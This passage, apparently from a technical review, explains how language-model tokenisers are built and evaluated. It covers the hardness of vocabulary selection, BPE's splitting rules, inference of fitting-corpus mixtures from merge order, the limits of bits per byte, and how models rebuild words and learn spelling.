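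Trying every possible set of pieces is impractical. The toy corpus contains 53 different strings of two or more symbols, and there are about 19.5 billion ways to choose ten of them. A real corpus has millions of such strings.

Whittington, Bachmann and Pimentel (2024) proved in *Tokenisation is NP-Complete* that finding a vocabulary of a permitted size that encodes a text in at most a given number of tokens is an NP-complete problem. A computer can quickly check a proposed vocabulary by encoding the text and counting the tokens. "NP-complete" means that a fast method of finding such a vocabulary for any text would also give a fast method for a huge class of other problems, including many in scheduling and route planning. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

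The proof translates a known hard problem into a tokenisation problem. The known problem is to set a list of variables to true or false so that as many conditions as possible hold. Whittington and colleagues construct a text in which each variable has two candidate strings, one for "true" and one for "false", and the vocabulary has room for only one of them. The text compresses to the required length exactly when enough conditions hold. Any method that finds the best vocabulary quickly would therefore solve the original problem quickly too.

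*Tokenisation over Bounded Alphabets is Hard* (Kastreva, Whittington and colleagues, 2025) later proved that the problem stays NP-complete even for text written with only two symbols. *Pair-Merge Tokenisation Is Hard to Approximate on Binary Strings* (Baliga, Xie and Byju, 2026) showed that, unless all NP-complete problems have fast algorithms, no fast algorithm can guarantee on every input a final token count much better than making no merges at all. But this result relies on artificial texts and on far more merges, relative to the text, than real tokenisers use, and Baliga and colleagues say it does not show BPE to be bad on natural text. They also cite a guarantee that BPE always saves at least a third as many symbols as the best possible merges would.

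On real text BPE does far better than that. Tempus, Whittington and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenisation via Convex Relaxations*, represented each candidate token by a switch that is either 0 (left out) or 1 (included). Finding the best setting of the switches is the NP-complete problem. If the switches can also take values in between, such as 0.4, standard software can solve it efficiently. The result isn't a usable vocabulary, since a token can't be 40% present, but no real vocabulary can encode the text in fewer tokens. This gives a limit against which to measure BPE:

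| Vocabulary size | BPE's token count above the limit |
|---|---|
| 8,192 | 3.3% |
| 16,384 | 2.2% |
| 32,768 | 1.3% |
| 65,536 | 0.7% |
| 131,072 | 0.4% |
| 262,144 | 0.2% |

The toy corpus was misleading here because a large vocabulary has room for both BPE's intermediate steps and the strings that matter most. Tempus and colleagues also rounded the fractional switches to whole ones and obtained real vocabularies even closer to the limit. *Tokenization with Split Trees* (2026) uses a similar approach but cuts words differently, and again very few switches needed rounding.

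Pickled ML found vocabularies that are provably optimal in some settings. The method repeatedly adds constraints that rule out fractional solutions without excluding any real vocabulary, a technique also used to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. OpenAI's coding agent Codex found the most effective family of constraints by analysing examples from a brute-force search. These vocabularies are optimal only for text already split into words, so they do not compete with SuperBPE, which saves far more tokens by allowing tokens to span multiple words.

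### Why better compression need not give a better model

If a vocabulary may contain any string, the best way to compress a single text is to make the whole text one token, which would be useless for any other text. Real vocabularies are far from this extreme, but one that is optimal for the text it was fitted to may still do worse on new text. When Tempus and colleagues refitted their vocabularies to different samples of the same data, the results varied more than BPE's did.

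Token counts also don't measure how hard the tokens are to predict. Fewer tokens save computation, but each one carries more information on average. Tempus and colleagues trained models with BPE and with their own vocabularies to see how much getting closer to the limit helped. The better of their two main versions usually lowered bits per byte (the prediction loss per byte of text), but at 32,768 entries it lowered the smallest models' loss only from 0.8536 to 0.8525. Increasing BPE's vocabulary from 8,192 to 32,768 entries lowered it much more, from 0.8785 to 0.8536.

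Benchmark scores were mixed. With 8,192 entries, the new vocabulary had its largest compression advantage over BPE, but the largest model scored 0.251 with it and 0.270 with BPE. Each score comes from a single training run, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

SuperBPE gives a similar result with larger differences in compression. The version with the fewest tokens, whose transition came at 80,000 entries, beat BPE by 3.1 points on the 30 tests. The version with the transition at 180,000 used about 9% more tokens and beat BPE by 4.0 points. Yet it was slightly worse than BPE on bits per byte, the usual measure of prediction (0.7482 against 0.7465), so that measure did not match the test results either.

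Designers would ideally choose the vocabulary that leads to the best model, but Whittington and colleagues point out that measuring this requires training a model for every candidate vocabulary. Designers instead optimise token counts or likelihood because these can be calculated from the text alone.

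## What designers still decide by hand

Before BPE can count pairs, designers must choose its starting symbols, the boundaries that pairs may not cross and the text in which to count them. They also decide when it stops merging. GPT-2's tokeniser is a good example of these choices because OpenAI published its splitting pattern and merge list, though it never published the program used to learn the merges.

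### From writing to bytes

The Unicode standard gives every character in 161 scripts a number, and its three official encodings turn those numbers into bytes. The letter "h" has the number 104. UTF-8 stores it as one byte, UTF-16 as two (one of them zero) and UTF-32 as four (three of them zero). Karpathy and Turgutlu cite the wasted zeros as a reason to prefer UTF-8. But UTF-8 takes more space than UTF-16 for some scripts. The five characters of the Korean greeting 안녕하세요 take 15 bytes in UTF-8 and 10 in UTF-16.

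Designers also decide whether to clean up the text. Unicode offers two ways to write "ö", as a single character or as an "o" followed by a separate mark, so "coöperate" can be 10 or 11 bytes long and look the same on screen. A clean-up rule can convert one form to the other, or drop the dots altogether. Alqahtani and colleagues suggest changing "coöperate" to "cooperate" so that scanned and historical texts do not produce inconsistent splits. In German, the same rule would turn "schön" (beautiful) into "schon" (already). OpenAI's tokenisers have no clean-up step, so decoding recovers the original text exactly.

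### The splitting pattern

Pre-tokenisation means splitting text by hand-written rules before fitting the vocabulary, and again before tokenising new text. Merges can then happen only inside the resulting pieces. GPT-2's rules are a one-line regular expression, a compact pattern that describes strings. It lists 12 alternatives, which the program tries in order at each position in the text. In it, `\p{L}` stands for any letter, `\p{N}` for any digit or other numeral, `\s` for a space or line break, `+` for "one or more" and `?` for "optional".

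| Alternative | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `'s` `'t` `'re` `'ve` `'m` `'ll` `'d` | Seven English endings | "how's" → "how", "'s" |
| ` ?\p{L}+` | A run of letters, with the space before it | "Hello world" → "Hello", " world" |
| ` ?\p{N}+` | A run of digits, with the space before it | "world123" → "world", "123" |
| ` ?[^\s\p{L}\p{N}]+` | A run of other symbols, with the space before it | "you!!!??" → "you", "!!!??" |
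| `\s+(?!\S)` | A run of spaces, minus the last one if text follows | five spaces and "you" → four spaces, " you" |
| `\s+` | Any white space still left | a single line break before a word |

The fifth alternative looks fussy, but it means that " you" is the same piece after one space or after five.

Some of the rules work less well than intended. The seven contraction endings are in lower case and use the straight apostrophe, so "HOW'S" is split into three pieces ("HOW", "'", "S") instead of two, and so is "how’s" with a curly apostrophe. OpenAI's developers wrote in a code comment that they should have made the rule ignore case, and GPT-4's pattern does.

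Unicode classes the vowel signs that Hindi attaches to its consonants as marks, not letters, so `\p{L}` does not match them. The word हिन्दी ("Hindi") has three consonants and three attached signs, and GPT-2's pattern splits it between all of them, so it needs at least six tokens, however large the vocabulary. GPT-4's pattern lets one non-letter join the letters after it, which reduces the minimum to four. The o200k_base pattern treats the signs as part of the word, so a single token could cover it.

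GPT-2 had a similar problem with Python code, which uses spaces at the start of a line to show structure. Karpathy and Turgutlu found that GPT-2's tokeniser gives each of those spaces its own token. The published pattern keeps a run of spaces together, so they infer that OpenAI had a further rule against merging spaces. GPT-4's tokeniser merges them.

Most developers still write pre-tokenisation patterns. According to *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026), gpt-oss, Llama 4, DeepSeek-3.2 and Qwen-3 use regular expressions. Google's Gemma 3 has only a rule about spaces, and CodeLlama, a 2023 model for programming, has no pre-tokenisation.

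### Digits

GPT-2's pattern keeps a run of digits whole, so the learned merges determine how it is split into tokens. As a result, "127" is one token and "677" is two, presumably because "127" was more common in the corpus. Later designers have mostly preferred a fixed rule for splitting digits.

| Rule | Pieces for "1234567" |
|---|---|
| Whole run (GPT-2) | "1234567", which the merges may then divide |
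| Up to three digits (GPT-4, GPT-4o) | "123", "456", "7" |
| Single digits | "1", "2", "3", "4", "5", "6", "7" |

The three-digit rule splits numbers more regularly. Only 1,110 strings have one to three digits, few enough for a large vocabulary to include them all. But the rule groups digits from the left, whereas people group them from the right, as in 1,234,567. These choices affect how well models do arithmetic.

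### The fitting corpus

Developers rarely publish the text to which they fitted a tokeniser. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, showed that the order of the merges reveals much of its make-up. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's list, for example, joins a semicolon to a line break, which is how lines end in many programming languages. No other pair was more frequent at that point, so the corpus must have contained a lot of code. (The pattern had to change too. GPT-2's separates punctuation from line breaks, so no amount of code could have produced this token.)

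The method turns this reasoning into inequalities. Let α_i be the unknown share of category i in the corpus, and let c_i(p) be how often pair p occurs in a sample of that category after all the earlier merges. If the next merge in the list joined pair m, then for every other pair p:

Σ_i α_i c_i(m) ≥ Σ_i α_i c_i(p)

Suppose a corpus contains only English and code, with these invented frequencies per thousand symbols:

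| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| space + space | 1 | 30 |
| t + h | 12 | 2 |
| ; + line break | 0 | 10 |

Let α be the share of English in the corpus. If the first merge joined two spaces, that pair was at least as frequent as t + h, so α + 30(1 − α) ≥ 12α + 2(1 − α), and English made up at most 72% of the corpus. If the second merge joined t + h rather than a semicolon and a line break, then 12α + 2(1 − α) ≥ 10(1 − α), and English made up at least 40%. Repeating the comparison over thousands of merges narrows the range much further.

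Researchers have only samples of each category, not the original corpus, so some inequalities will conflict. The linear program therefore allows violations and finds the shares that minimise their total. Standard software solves linear programs well, though solving one for a commercial tokeniser can take up to a day.

To measure accuracy, Hayase and colleagues trained 100 tokenisers on known mixtures in each of several settings. The table shows typical errors in percentage points, converted from their squared errors. The simpler methods were based on either how well a tokeniser compresses each category or how many of its tokens belong to each.

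| Mixture | Random guess | Better simple method | Merge order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 natural languages | 12 | 5.3 | 0.015 |
| 10 programming languages | 12 | 5.1 | 0.07 |
| 5 kinds of English text | 20 | 14 | 1.3 |

Kinds of English text are hardest to tell apart because books and web pages use mostly the same words.

They then applied the method to published tokenisers. GPT-2's corpus came out as 99.1% English, as expected, since OpenAI had filtered its training data for English. GPT-4o's was 39% non-English text, with 68 languages above 0.1% each. Here are some of the other estimates, in per cent:

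| Tokeniser | English | Code | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX | 82 | 15 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 34 | 63 | 3 |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 39 | 58 | 4 |
| Gemma | 46 | 26 | 28 |
| Llama 3 (added merges only) | 21 | 30 | 49 |

These estimates are probably less accurate than the controlled ones. When Hayase and colleagues took their samples from Wikipedia for tokenisers fitted to web pages, the typical error for ten languages rose from 0.015 points to 1.7. They also inferred that books made up 23% of the text used to fit the first Llama model's tokeniser, while Meta had reported 4.5% for the model's training data. They suggest that Meta fitted the tokeniser to different text, but some of the gap could be error. The broad differences between languages and code are much larger than any error they measured.

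The table lists Llama 3 with "added merges only" because Meta kept GPT-3.5's 100,000 merges and added 27,744. Together with the 256 bytes, these make exactly 128,000 entries. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that OLMo 2, an openly documented research model, also builds on OpenAI's list. OpenAI's decision to fit a vocabulary mostly to code therefore still affects the tokens of other developers' models.

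### Rule, size and special tokens

The choice of fitting rule can change how a word is split. On the toy corpus, "lower" is a single token under the WordPiece score and four symbols under BPE. The rule matters less with large English vocabularies. Alqahtani and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of common words are single tokens, which leaves only a small part of the text where tokenisers can differ.

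The effect of vocabulary size is easiest to see in small vocabularies. Schaeffer and Koyejo fitted one long BPE list to English web text and cut it off at different lengths. With 300 entries, the answer labels of a multiple-choice test (a space followed by A, B, C or D) take two tokens each. The labels become single tokens at 327, 336, 380 and 413 entries. Developers of large models choose quite different vocabulary sizes, and not all choose large ones. Park and colleagues list only 32,768 entries for Mistral Large 2, which has more than 100 billion parameters.

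GPT-2's only special token is number 50256, the end-of-document marker. GPT-4's tokeniser has five: the same marker, one for the end of a prompt, and three that let a model fill a gap in the middle of a text. According to Hayase and colleagues, OpenAI also made a version of GPT-2's vocabulary with 24 extra tokens at the end, each a run of spaces. These look like a manual fix for the indentation problem.

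Special tokens bypass the merges. In source code, GPT-2's end-of-document marker is a string of 13 characters, the word "endoftext" between brackets and bars. The string becomes one token if a program treats it as the marker; otherwise, the splitting pattern separates the letters from the symbols, producing at least three tokens. Software has to control when the string counts as the marker, because a user who types it could otherwise make a model behave as though the document had ended.

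GPT-2's tokeniser as a whole looks like this:

| Part | Origin | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Single-byte entries | Hand-written, in a computing standard | 256 entries |
| Clean-up rules | Hand-written | none |
| Splitting pattern, including the digit rule | Hand-written | 12 alternatives |
| Rule for selecting the corpus | Hand-written | English pages linked from Reddit |
| Fitting rule | Hand-written | BPE |
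| Stopping point | Number set by designers | 50,000 merges |
| Which pairs to merge, in which order | Fitted to data | 50,000 entries |
| End-of-document marker | Hand-written | 1 entry |

Merges produced 99.5% of GPT-2's 50,257 vocabulary entries, and OpenAI's engineers wrote one by hand. The proportions are similar in gpt-oss. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* reports 199,998 ordinary entries, of which 199,742 are longer than a byte. The other 1,090 rows in the model's embedding table are special tokens and slots reserved for them. These counts understate the designers' influence because they omit the splitting pattern, which rules out every token that would cross one of its boundaries.

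### No neutral score

Designers would like to compare tokenisers by how well models predict text with them. The loss per token is no use for this, because different tokenisers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens. Most researchers use bits per byte instead, and many of them describe it as independent of the tokeniser. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that it isn't. They write it as a product:

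bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (bits / token)

A token costs −log₂ p bits if the model gave it probability p. An untrained model gives all V entries in the vocabulary roughly the same probability, 1/V, so every token costs log₂ V bits. For N tokens that cover B bytes:

bits per byte (untrained) = (N / B) × log₂ V

A larger vocabulary lowers the first factor and raises the second, but the two changes do not cancel. On English web text:

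| Entries (V) | Bits per token | Tokens per byte | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8.0 | 1.00 | 8.00 |
| 24,114 | 14.6 | 0.22 | 3.24 |
| 1,048,576 | 20.0 | 0.20 | 3.93 |

The model with a vocabulary of 24,114 entries gets the best score, even though none of these models has learned anything. The best size is 117,360 entries on Russian, 8,271 on computer code and just 504 on Hindi. On Chinese, Schaeffer and Koyejo found no minimum at sizes up to about a million entries. The splitting pattern probably explains much of the Hindi result, because they used GPT-2's pattern for every corpus. Even with 262,144 entries, their Hindi tokens average only four bytes, little more than one Hindi character.

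Fitting a tokeniser's vocabulary to text gives a model a head start in prediction. An untrained model that works in bytes gives " great", which is six bytes long, a probability of 1 in 256⁶, or about 1 in 281 trillion. An untrained model that uses o200k_base, where " great" is one token, gives it a probability of about 1 in 200,000.

Schaeffer and Koyejo then prove that no other measure can fix this without losing something else. They consider three properties that a fair measure ought to have:

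1. For a given tokeniser, only the true probabilities of texts get the best expected score.
2. Two systems that give every text the same probability get the same score, whatever their tokenisers.
3. Untrained models get the same score under every tokeniser.

The proof starts with two tokenisers, A and B, whose untrained models give texts different probabilities. Suppose texts actually occur with the probabilities given by A's untrained model. A second model, also built on tokeniser A, copies the predictions of B's untrained model. By property 1, A's untrained model scores better than the copy. By property 2, the copy scores the same as B's untrained model. A's untrained model therefore scores better than B's, which contradicts property 3. The proof assumes that a model can represent any set of probabilities, which a real network of limited size may not be able to do.

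Bits per byte has the first two properties but lacks the third. Subtracting each tokeniser's untrained score would make untrained models tie, but then two systems with identical predictions could get different scores. The choice of measure can also change which vocabulary size scores best. Schaeffer and Koyejo reanalysed 56 results that Tao and colleagues published in 2024. On bits per character (equivalent to bits per byte on a single text), the largest vocabulary tested, 96,256 entries, scored best at every model size. On a rival measure, which compares each model with one that uses only token frequencies, the best sizes were between 10,240 and 48,128.

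It is less clear how much this matters after training. An untrained model scores 0.88 bits per byte better with a 200,000-entry SuperBPE vocabulary than with ordinary BPE. But when Liu and colleagues trained models with the two vocabularies, that lead disappeared and BPE scored slightly better.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also examined models with 85 different tokenisers, all trained on the same documents. They measured bits per byte on the text of four benchmarks and compared it with the benchmark scores. The strongest correlation was −0.30, on arithmetic problems. Tomasz Limisiewicz, another tokenisation researcher, objected that bits per byte is meant for held-out training text, where it gives a good early signal. Schaeffer and Koyejo's own figures partly support him, since the correlation with the arithmetic scores was −0.65 on such text. But when they used multilingual text, models with worse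 bits per byte did better on two of the four benchmarks. Designers therefore have to choose which text to measure on as well as which measure to use.

### Does working in bytes remove the design?

In a position paper of January 2026, Alqahtani and colleagues argue that developers should design a tokeniser together with its model, test it on the languages and subjects it will serve, and document the reasons for their choices. They accept that reusing an existing tokeniser is often sensible, but want developers to check that it suits the new purpose. A poor fit adds computation to every query for as long as the model is in use.

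The paper contains no new experiments, and Alqahtani and colleagues describe its claims as hypotheses. The case looks strongest for languages other than English. Schaeffer and Koyejo cite work by Lotz and colleagues (2025) in which the tokeniser mattered little for English tasks but consistently for multilingual ones, and the splitting of हिन्दी into six pieces shows how a single rule can have this effect. Other claims are harder to assess, such as the claim, based on earlier studies, that removing pre-tokenisation consistently makes models worse. But SuperBPE removes most pre-tokenisation partway through fitting and improved the average test score, so the useful question may be when to apply the rules.

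They also reject the idea that models which read raw bytes make tokeniser design unnecessary. In their view, such models "relocate" the design, because the network must now find words and word parts itself and handle much longer sequences. This is partly right. Someone still has to choose UTF-8, which uses three bytes for a Hindi letter and one for an English letter, and design a network that can process the longer sequences. But a byte-level model has no merge list, so nobody needs to choose a corpus, a fitting rule or a number of merges for it. The network learns to find words from data, and calling that relocated design blurs the difference between what engineers decide and what training produces.

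## What the model learns about its tokens and what it can write

If an engineer swapped the numbers of " great" and "ikt" in o200k_base, and also swapped their rows in the model's input and output tables, the model would give every text the same probability as before, because a token's number is only its position in the list. The model stores what it has learned about " great" in that token's rows and in the layers between the tables.

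Before training, the rows hold random numbers, so " great" is no closer to " good" than to a semicolon. Training changes them a little after each batch of predictions. The change is easiest to write down for the output table. As before, h is the model's final list of numbers and u_i is the row for token i. The score z_i is now written u_i · h, and the formula that turns scores into probabilities is called softmax:

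P(i) = exp(u_i · h) / Σ_j exp(u_j · h)

If the next token in the training text is y, the loss is −log P(y). To reduce it, a training step moves the row u_y in the direction of h, in proportion to 1 − P(y), and every other row u_i in the opposite direction, in proportion to P(i). For example, if the model gave " great" a probability of 0.2 and " great" came next, the row for " great" moves by 0.8h times a small step size. If " good" had a probability of 0.1, its row moves by −0.1h times the same step size.

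Over many thousands of such steps, tokens that tend to follow similar contexts get similar rows. The loss also changes the input table, through the layers, so tokens with similar effects on the text after them get similar input rows. Zimmerman and colleagues connect this to the linguist Zellig Harris's 1954 distributional hypothesis, which holds that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings.

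If a training context occurred 100 times and " great" followed it 30 times, the loss is lowest when the model gives " great" a probability of 0.3. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compares such counts with the predictions of Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public. In a sample that deliberately included many repeated contexts, the predictions matched the counts almost perfectly 20% of the time. But most long contexts occur only once, and a sentence that nobody has written before has no counts. Similar embeddings help in these cases because much of what the model learns about " good" also applies to " great".

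### Why a fixed vocabulary can write any text

A fixed list of tokens does not fix the list of possible texts, any more than an alphabet does. If the vocabulary includes all 256 bytes, the proof is short:

1. exp(x) is greater than 0 for every number x, so every token has a positive probability at every step, whatever came before it.
2. Any text is a finite string of bytes, b_1 to b_n. The model can write it as n single-byte tokens followed by the end-of-document marker.
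3. The probability of this sequence is P(b_1) × P(b_2 | b_1) × … × P(end | b_1 … b_n). A product of finitely many positive numbers is positive.

The model can therefore write a surname it has never encountered, or a sentence in a language that doesn't exist yet, though the probability may be tiny. If each byte had a probability of one in a thousand, a particular 20-byte name would appear on average once in 10^60 attempts. In practice, the probability depends heavily on context, and a model can easily repeat an unfamiliar name from the user's question.

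Real systems also break some of the proof's assumptions. Computers round very small probabilities to zero. Many selection rules discard unlikely tokens, for example by keeping only the most likely ones that together cover 95% of the probability. A rule that always picks the most likely token can produce only one text for each prompt. Any limit on the length of an answer rules out longer texts.

The proof also covers the many byte strings that are not valid UTF-8 and so are not text. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) proves that a vocabulary with even one token that is invalid by itself can produce invalid output, because the model can write that token and stop. Every vocabulary with all 256 bytes has such tokens, since half of the byte values are never a character on their own.

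Software usually displays invalid bytes as a replacement character, often a question mark in a diamond. This can happen even when the model's output is correct, if the program decodes each token separately as it arrives. For example, o200k_base splits the Japanese character 誕 between two tokens, so such a program displays replacement characters instead. Firestone and colleagues trace such bugs in several widely used programs for running models, including vLLM and SGLang.

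A committee wrote the rules of UTF-8, but models have to learn them from examples. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) trained a 355-million-parameter model on English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Its prediction error levelled off after 2.1 billion tokens, but the model needed 4.2 billion to produce valid UTF-8 reliably.

### One text, several tokenisations

The single-byte sequence in the proof is usually only one of many ways to write a text. As in the Unigram method, the probability of the text is the sum over all of them, here all token sequences t that decode to it:

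P(text) = Σ_{t decodes to text} P(t)

Take a vocabulary of five tokens, "l", "o", "w", "lo" and "low". There are three ways to write "low". With invented probabilities, the chance that the model's output begins with these letters is:

| Tokenisation | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| low | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| lo + w | 0.02 × 0.5 | 0.010 |
| l + o + w | 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Total | | 0.611 |

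A BPE tokeniser that first merges l + o and then lo + w always turns the word "low" into a single token. This is the word's canonical tokenisation, and the only one that appears in the training data. The model still gives some probability to other tokenisations, such as lo + w, because softmax never gives any token zero probability.

The number of ways to tokenise a text grows very quickly with its length. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, find hundreds for "Hello, world", of which the canonical one is the most likely. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) likewise finds that most of a text's probability is in its canonical tokenisation. Much of the rest is in close variants, such as those with one token split in two.

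Researchers therefore usually calculate only the canonical term, which slightly underestimates P(text). Vieira and colleagues prove that ruling out non-canonical sequences improves a model's predictions. If canonical sequences have a total probability of Z, the expected loss per text falls by −log₂ Z bits, which is only 0.03 bits for Z = 0.98. The simplest way to rule out non-canonical sequences is to generate texts and discard those with a non-canonical tokenisation, which takes 1/Z attempts on average.

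### A limit on probabilities

Being able to write any text is different from being able to give every text the right probability. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 128,256 tokens, and its final list h has 4,096 numbers. Imagine a table of scores with one row for each of a million contexts and one column for each token. Every score is a product u_i · h, so the whole table S is the product of two narrower tables, H with the million lists h and U with the token rows:

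S = H Uᵀ, so rank(S) ≤ 4,096

The rank of a table is the number of independent rows it has. S has a million rows, but they must all be combinations of at most 4,096 of them, whereas a table of arbitrary scores could have a rank of 128,256. The model therefore cannot match some sets of next-token probabilities in all contexts at once, however long it trains. In 2018, Yang and colleagues named this the softmax bottleneck and argued that natural language needs a higher rank than models allow.

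In an extreme case, h is a single number and three tokens have the rows −1, 0 and 1. Their scores are −h, 0 and h, so the middle token can never have the highest score alone, and its probability never exceeds one third. Making h two numbers avoids this problem for any number of tokens. If the rows are different points on a circle, pointing h at a token's row gives that token the highest score, and making h longer brings its probability arbitrarily close to 1. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two numbers are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability in every context, to any precision.

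A trained model may arrange its tokens so that some can never be the most likely next token. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) cites earlier work on such tokens. A model that always picks the most likely token would never write them, though random sampling could still produce them.

Izzo tested whether natural text needs a high rank. He took the next-token counts for about 84,000 contexts and fitted the best possible table of scores with a rank of 2,560, the width of one of the Pythia models. This table matched the counts much better than even the largest trained model did, so the bottleneck explains little of the models' error on these contexts. However, 84,000 rows are much easier to fit than the roughly 300 billion predictions made in training, and Izzo leaves open whether the result would hold for a larger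 sample.

Godey and Artzi think the greater harm occurs during training. Each prediction produces a correction for every token's score, but the corrections must pass back through the output table to reach the layers. In five model families, 95 to 99% of the correction, measured by its length as a vector, was lost on the way. They also trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters with identical layers but output tables of different rank. The model with rank 4,096 needed about a sixteenth as much text as the one with rank 32 to reach the same loss.

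In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) confirms the compression but disputes the conclusion. Lowering the rank of the output table also restricts what a model can predict, so the experiment with eight models mixes two effects. Murugan separated them by training models that predicted with the full table but sent lower-rank corrections back to the layers. Halving the rank of the corrections raised the loss by 0.06, compared with 0.18 for halving the rank of the table itself. The part of the correction that doesn't reach the layers still trains the output table.

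Murugan's models had at most 2.26 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of Godey and Artzi's, so the effect in large models remains uncertain. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, have since added a second output path that can copy a token from earlier in the text. With 1.7 billion parameters, the new design reached the standard model's final loss 1.25 times faster and averaged 63.1 on seven tests, compared with 62.5 for the standard model. They attribute the gain mostly to a better route for corrections. But about 60% of the tokens in their training text had appeared earlier in the same passage, so easier copying may be valuable in itself. The evidence that the bottleneck slows training somewhat is currently stronger than the evidence that it prevents large models from matching natural text.

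### How models rebuild words

A word that the tokeniser has split reaches the model as separate embeddings, none of which represents the whole word. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for where Llama 2 7B puts such words back together. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens each and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces, keeping typical endings at the end. A simple classifier given only the model's internal list of numbers at the last piece told words from nonwords with 89% accuracy in the middle layers. At the second-to-last piece, accuracy was only 61%, so the classifier was not just detecting pieces that often occur together.

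They then split words that normally have their own token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". For 93.2% of these words, the list at the last piece was closer to the original word's embedding than to any other token's in at least one layer. For words that have no token of their own, they copied the list from the last piece into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word. It repeated 77.4% of them correctly when given the list from at least one layer, although it had never received such a list as input.

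*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that when a word or name is split into several tokens, information about the individual tokens fades in the early layers at the last token's position, as though the model had replaced them with a single unit.

These studies show where the whole word can be read off, but not which parts of the model produce it. Busigin and Pinter (2026) investigated this in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* by copying internal values from one run of Llama 2 7B to another. They compared pairs such as "po" + "or", which the model rebuilds well, and "err" + "or", which it rebuilds badly. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. In the "error" run, they replaced the second layer's attention output at "or" with the one from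 the "poor" run. This single change made the final result resemble "poor" instead of "error". Across about 6,400 pairs of words with the same last piece, the swap closed 53% of the gap between a failed run and a successful one.

Other pairs shared their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". For these pairs, swapping the attention output made almost no difference, while swapping the feed-forward output closed 53% of the gap. Attention therefore passes on a signal about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward part combines it with the last piece. In twelve models from eight families, most of this processing happened in the first 6 to 30% of the layers.

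A model can also fail to rebuild a word from its pieces. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" + "vanced", the model predicted sensible continuations such as "technology", but when they split it into "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft", apparently treating the "d" as the start of a new word. Their method compares the split word with the intact one, so it works only for words that also have a single token.

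Models often combine a word's tokens gradually, over several layers. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) followed the name "Layla", split into "L" + "ay" + "la". They could read off "Lay" in the first layer and the whole name in the fifth, and they found the same pattern in several languages. So models use many more units internally than their vocabularies contain, and nobody chose these extra units or fitted them with a separate algorithm.

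### Learning letters the model never sees

The opposite problem is getting from a token to its letters. Nothing in the number 2212 indicates that " great" begins with "g". Yet Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, found that Llama 3 8B, given three examples, correctly spelled 94.4% of nearly 20,000 lower-case tokens with at least five letters. Amber, an older design with a smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.9% correctly.

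A token's embedding contains only part of its spelling. Hiraoka and Inui trained classifiers to predict each letter of a token from its embedding. In the three models with large vocabularies, the classifiers identified the first letter more than 80% of the time but were less accurate with each later letter. In Llama 3, the later letters became much easier to predict from the model's internal values a little before the middle layer. A model that can spell a token may still be unable to answer other questions about its letters, such as how many times each one appears.

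Where does this knowledge come from? Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trained small models on altered versions of the same web text. A classifier then had to decide from a token's embedding whether the token contained a given letter. Half of the tokens did, so guessing would score 50%. Long tokens contain more letters, so the researchers also matched the lengths of the two groups. Here are the scores in per cent:

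| Training text | BPE tokens | Whole words as tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 66.7 | 61.2 |
| Each unit consistently replaced by its own random string | 53.8 | 50.0 |
| Every letter replaced at random each time | 58.2 | 50.0 |

Replacing words with random strings preserves grammar and the relations between words but removes the links between spelling and meaning. The scores fell by more than 11 points, so the model must normally learn some letters from those links. Word endings are one example, since a token that behaves like an adverb probably contains "l" and "y". When Sato and Sasano stripped endings from the training text, the whole-word score fell from 61.2 to 57.3.

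The 58.2% for random letters is more surprising, because such text has no spelling rules to learn. The information comes from the tokeniser. In the five-token vocabulary above, "lo" never comes before "w" in canonical text, because the tokeniser would have merged them into "low". A token's possible neighbours therefore reveal something about its letters. In another experiment, with a simplified tokeniser, the score on random letters was 62.4%, but it fell to 50.1% when the researchers replaced the tokens at random, which removed the traces of the merges.

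English spelling provides another clue. Sato and Sasano cut words into three-letter pieces so that merges played no part. The classifier scored at chance (50.1%) on pieces at the start of a word but 80.3% on later pieces, since the preceding letters limit what can follow.

Sato and Sasano also correct a 2022 result from Kaushal and Mahowald, who reported higher scores for several public models. According to Sato and Sasano, those headline figures apply only to the letter "z". Across all letters, with lengths matched, GPT-J scores 84.0% and GPT-2 scores 75.5%. Sato and Sasano's own models were small and trained only on English. They could not rule out that models also learn from word lists and spelling rules on the web, and those sources may matter more for large models.

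Designers can also give the model each token's spelling directly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) learns an embedding for each of the 256 bytes and combines those of a token's first 16 bytes in a way that reflects their order. The model then takes as input the average of this combined embedding and the token's ordinary embedding.

### Adding tokens and coining words

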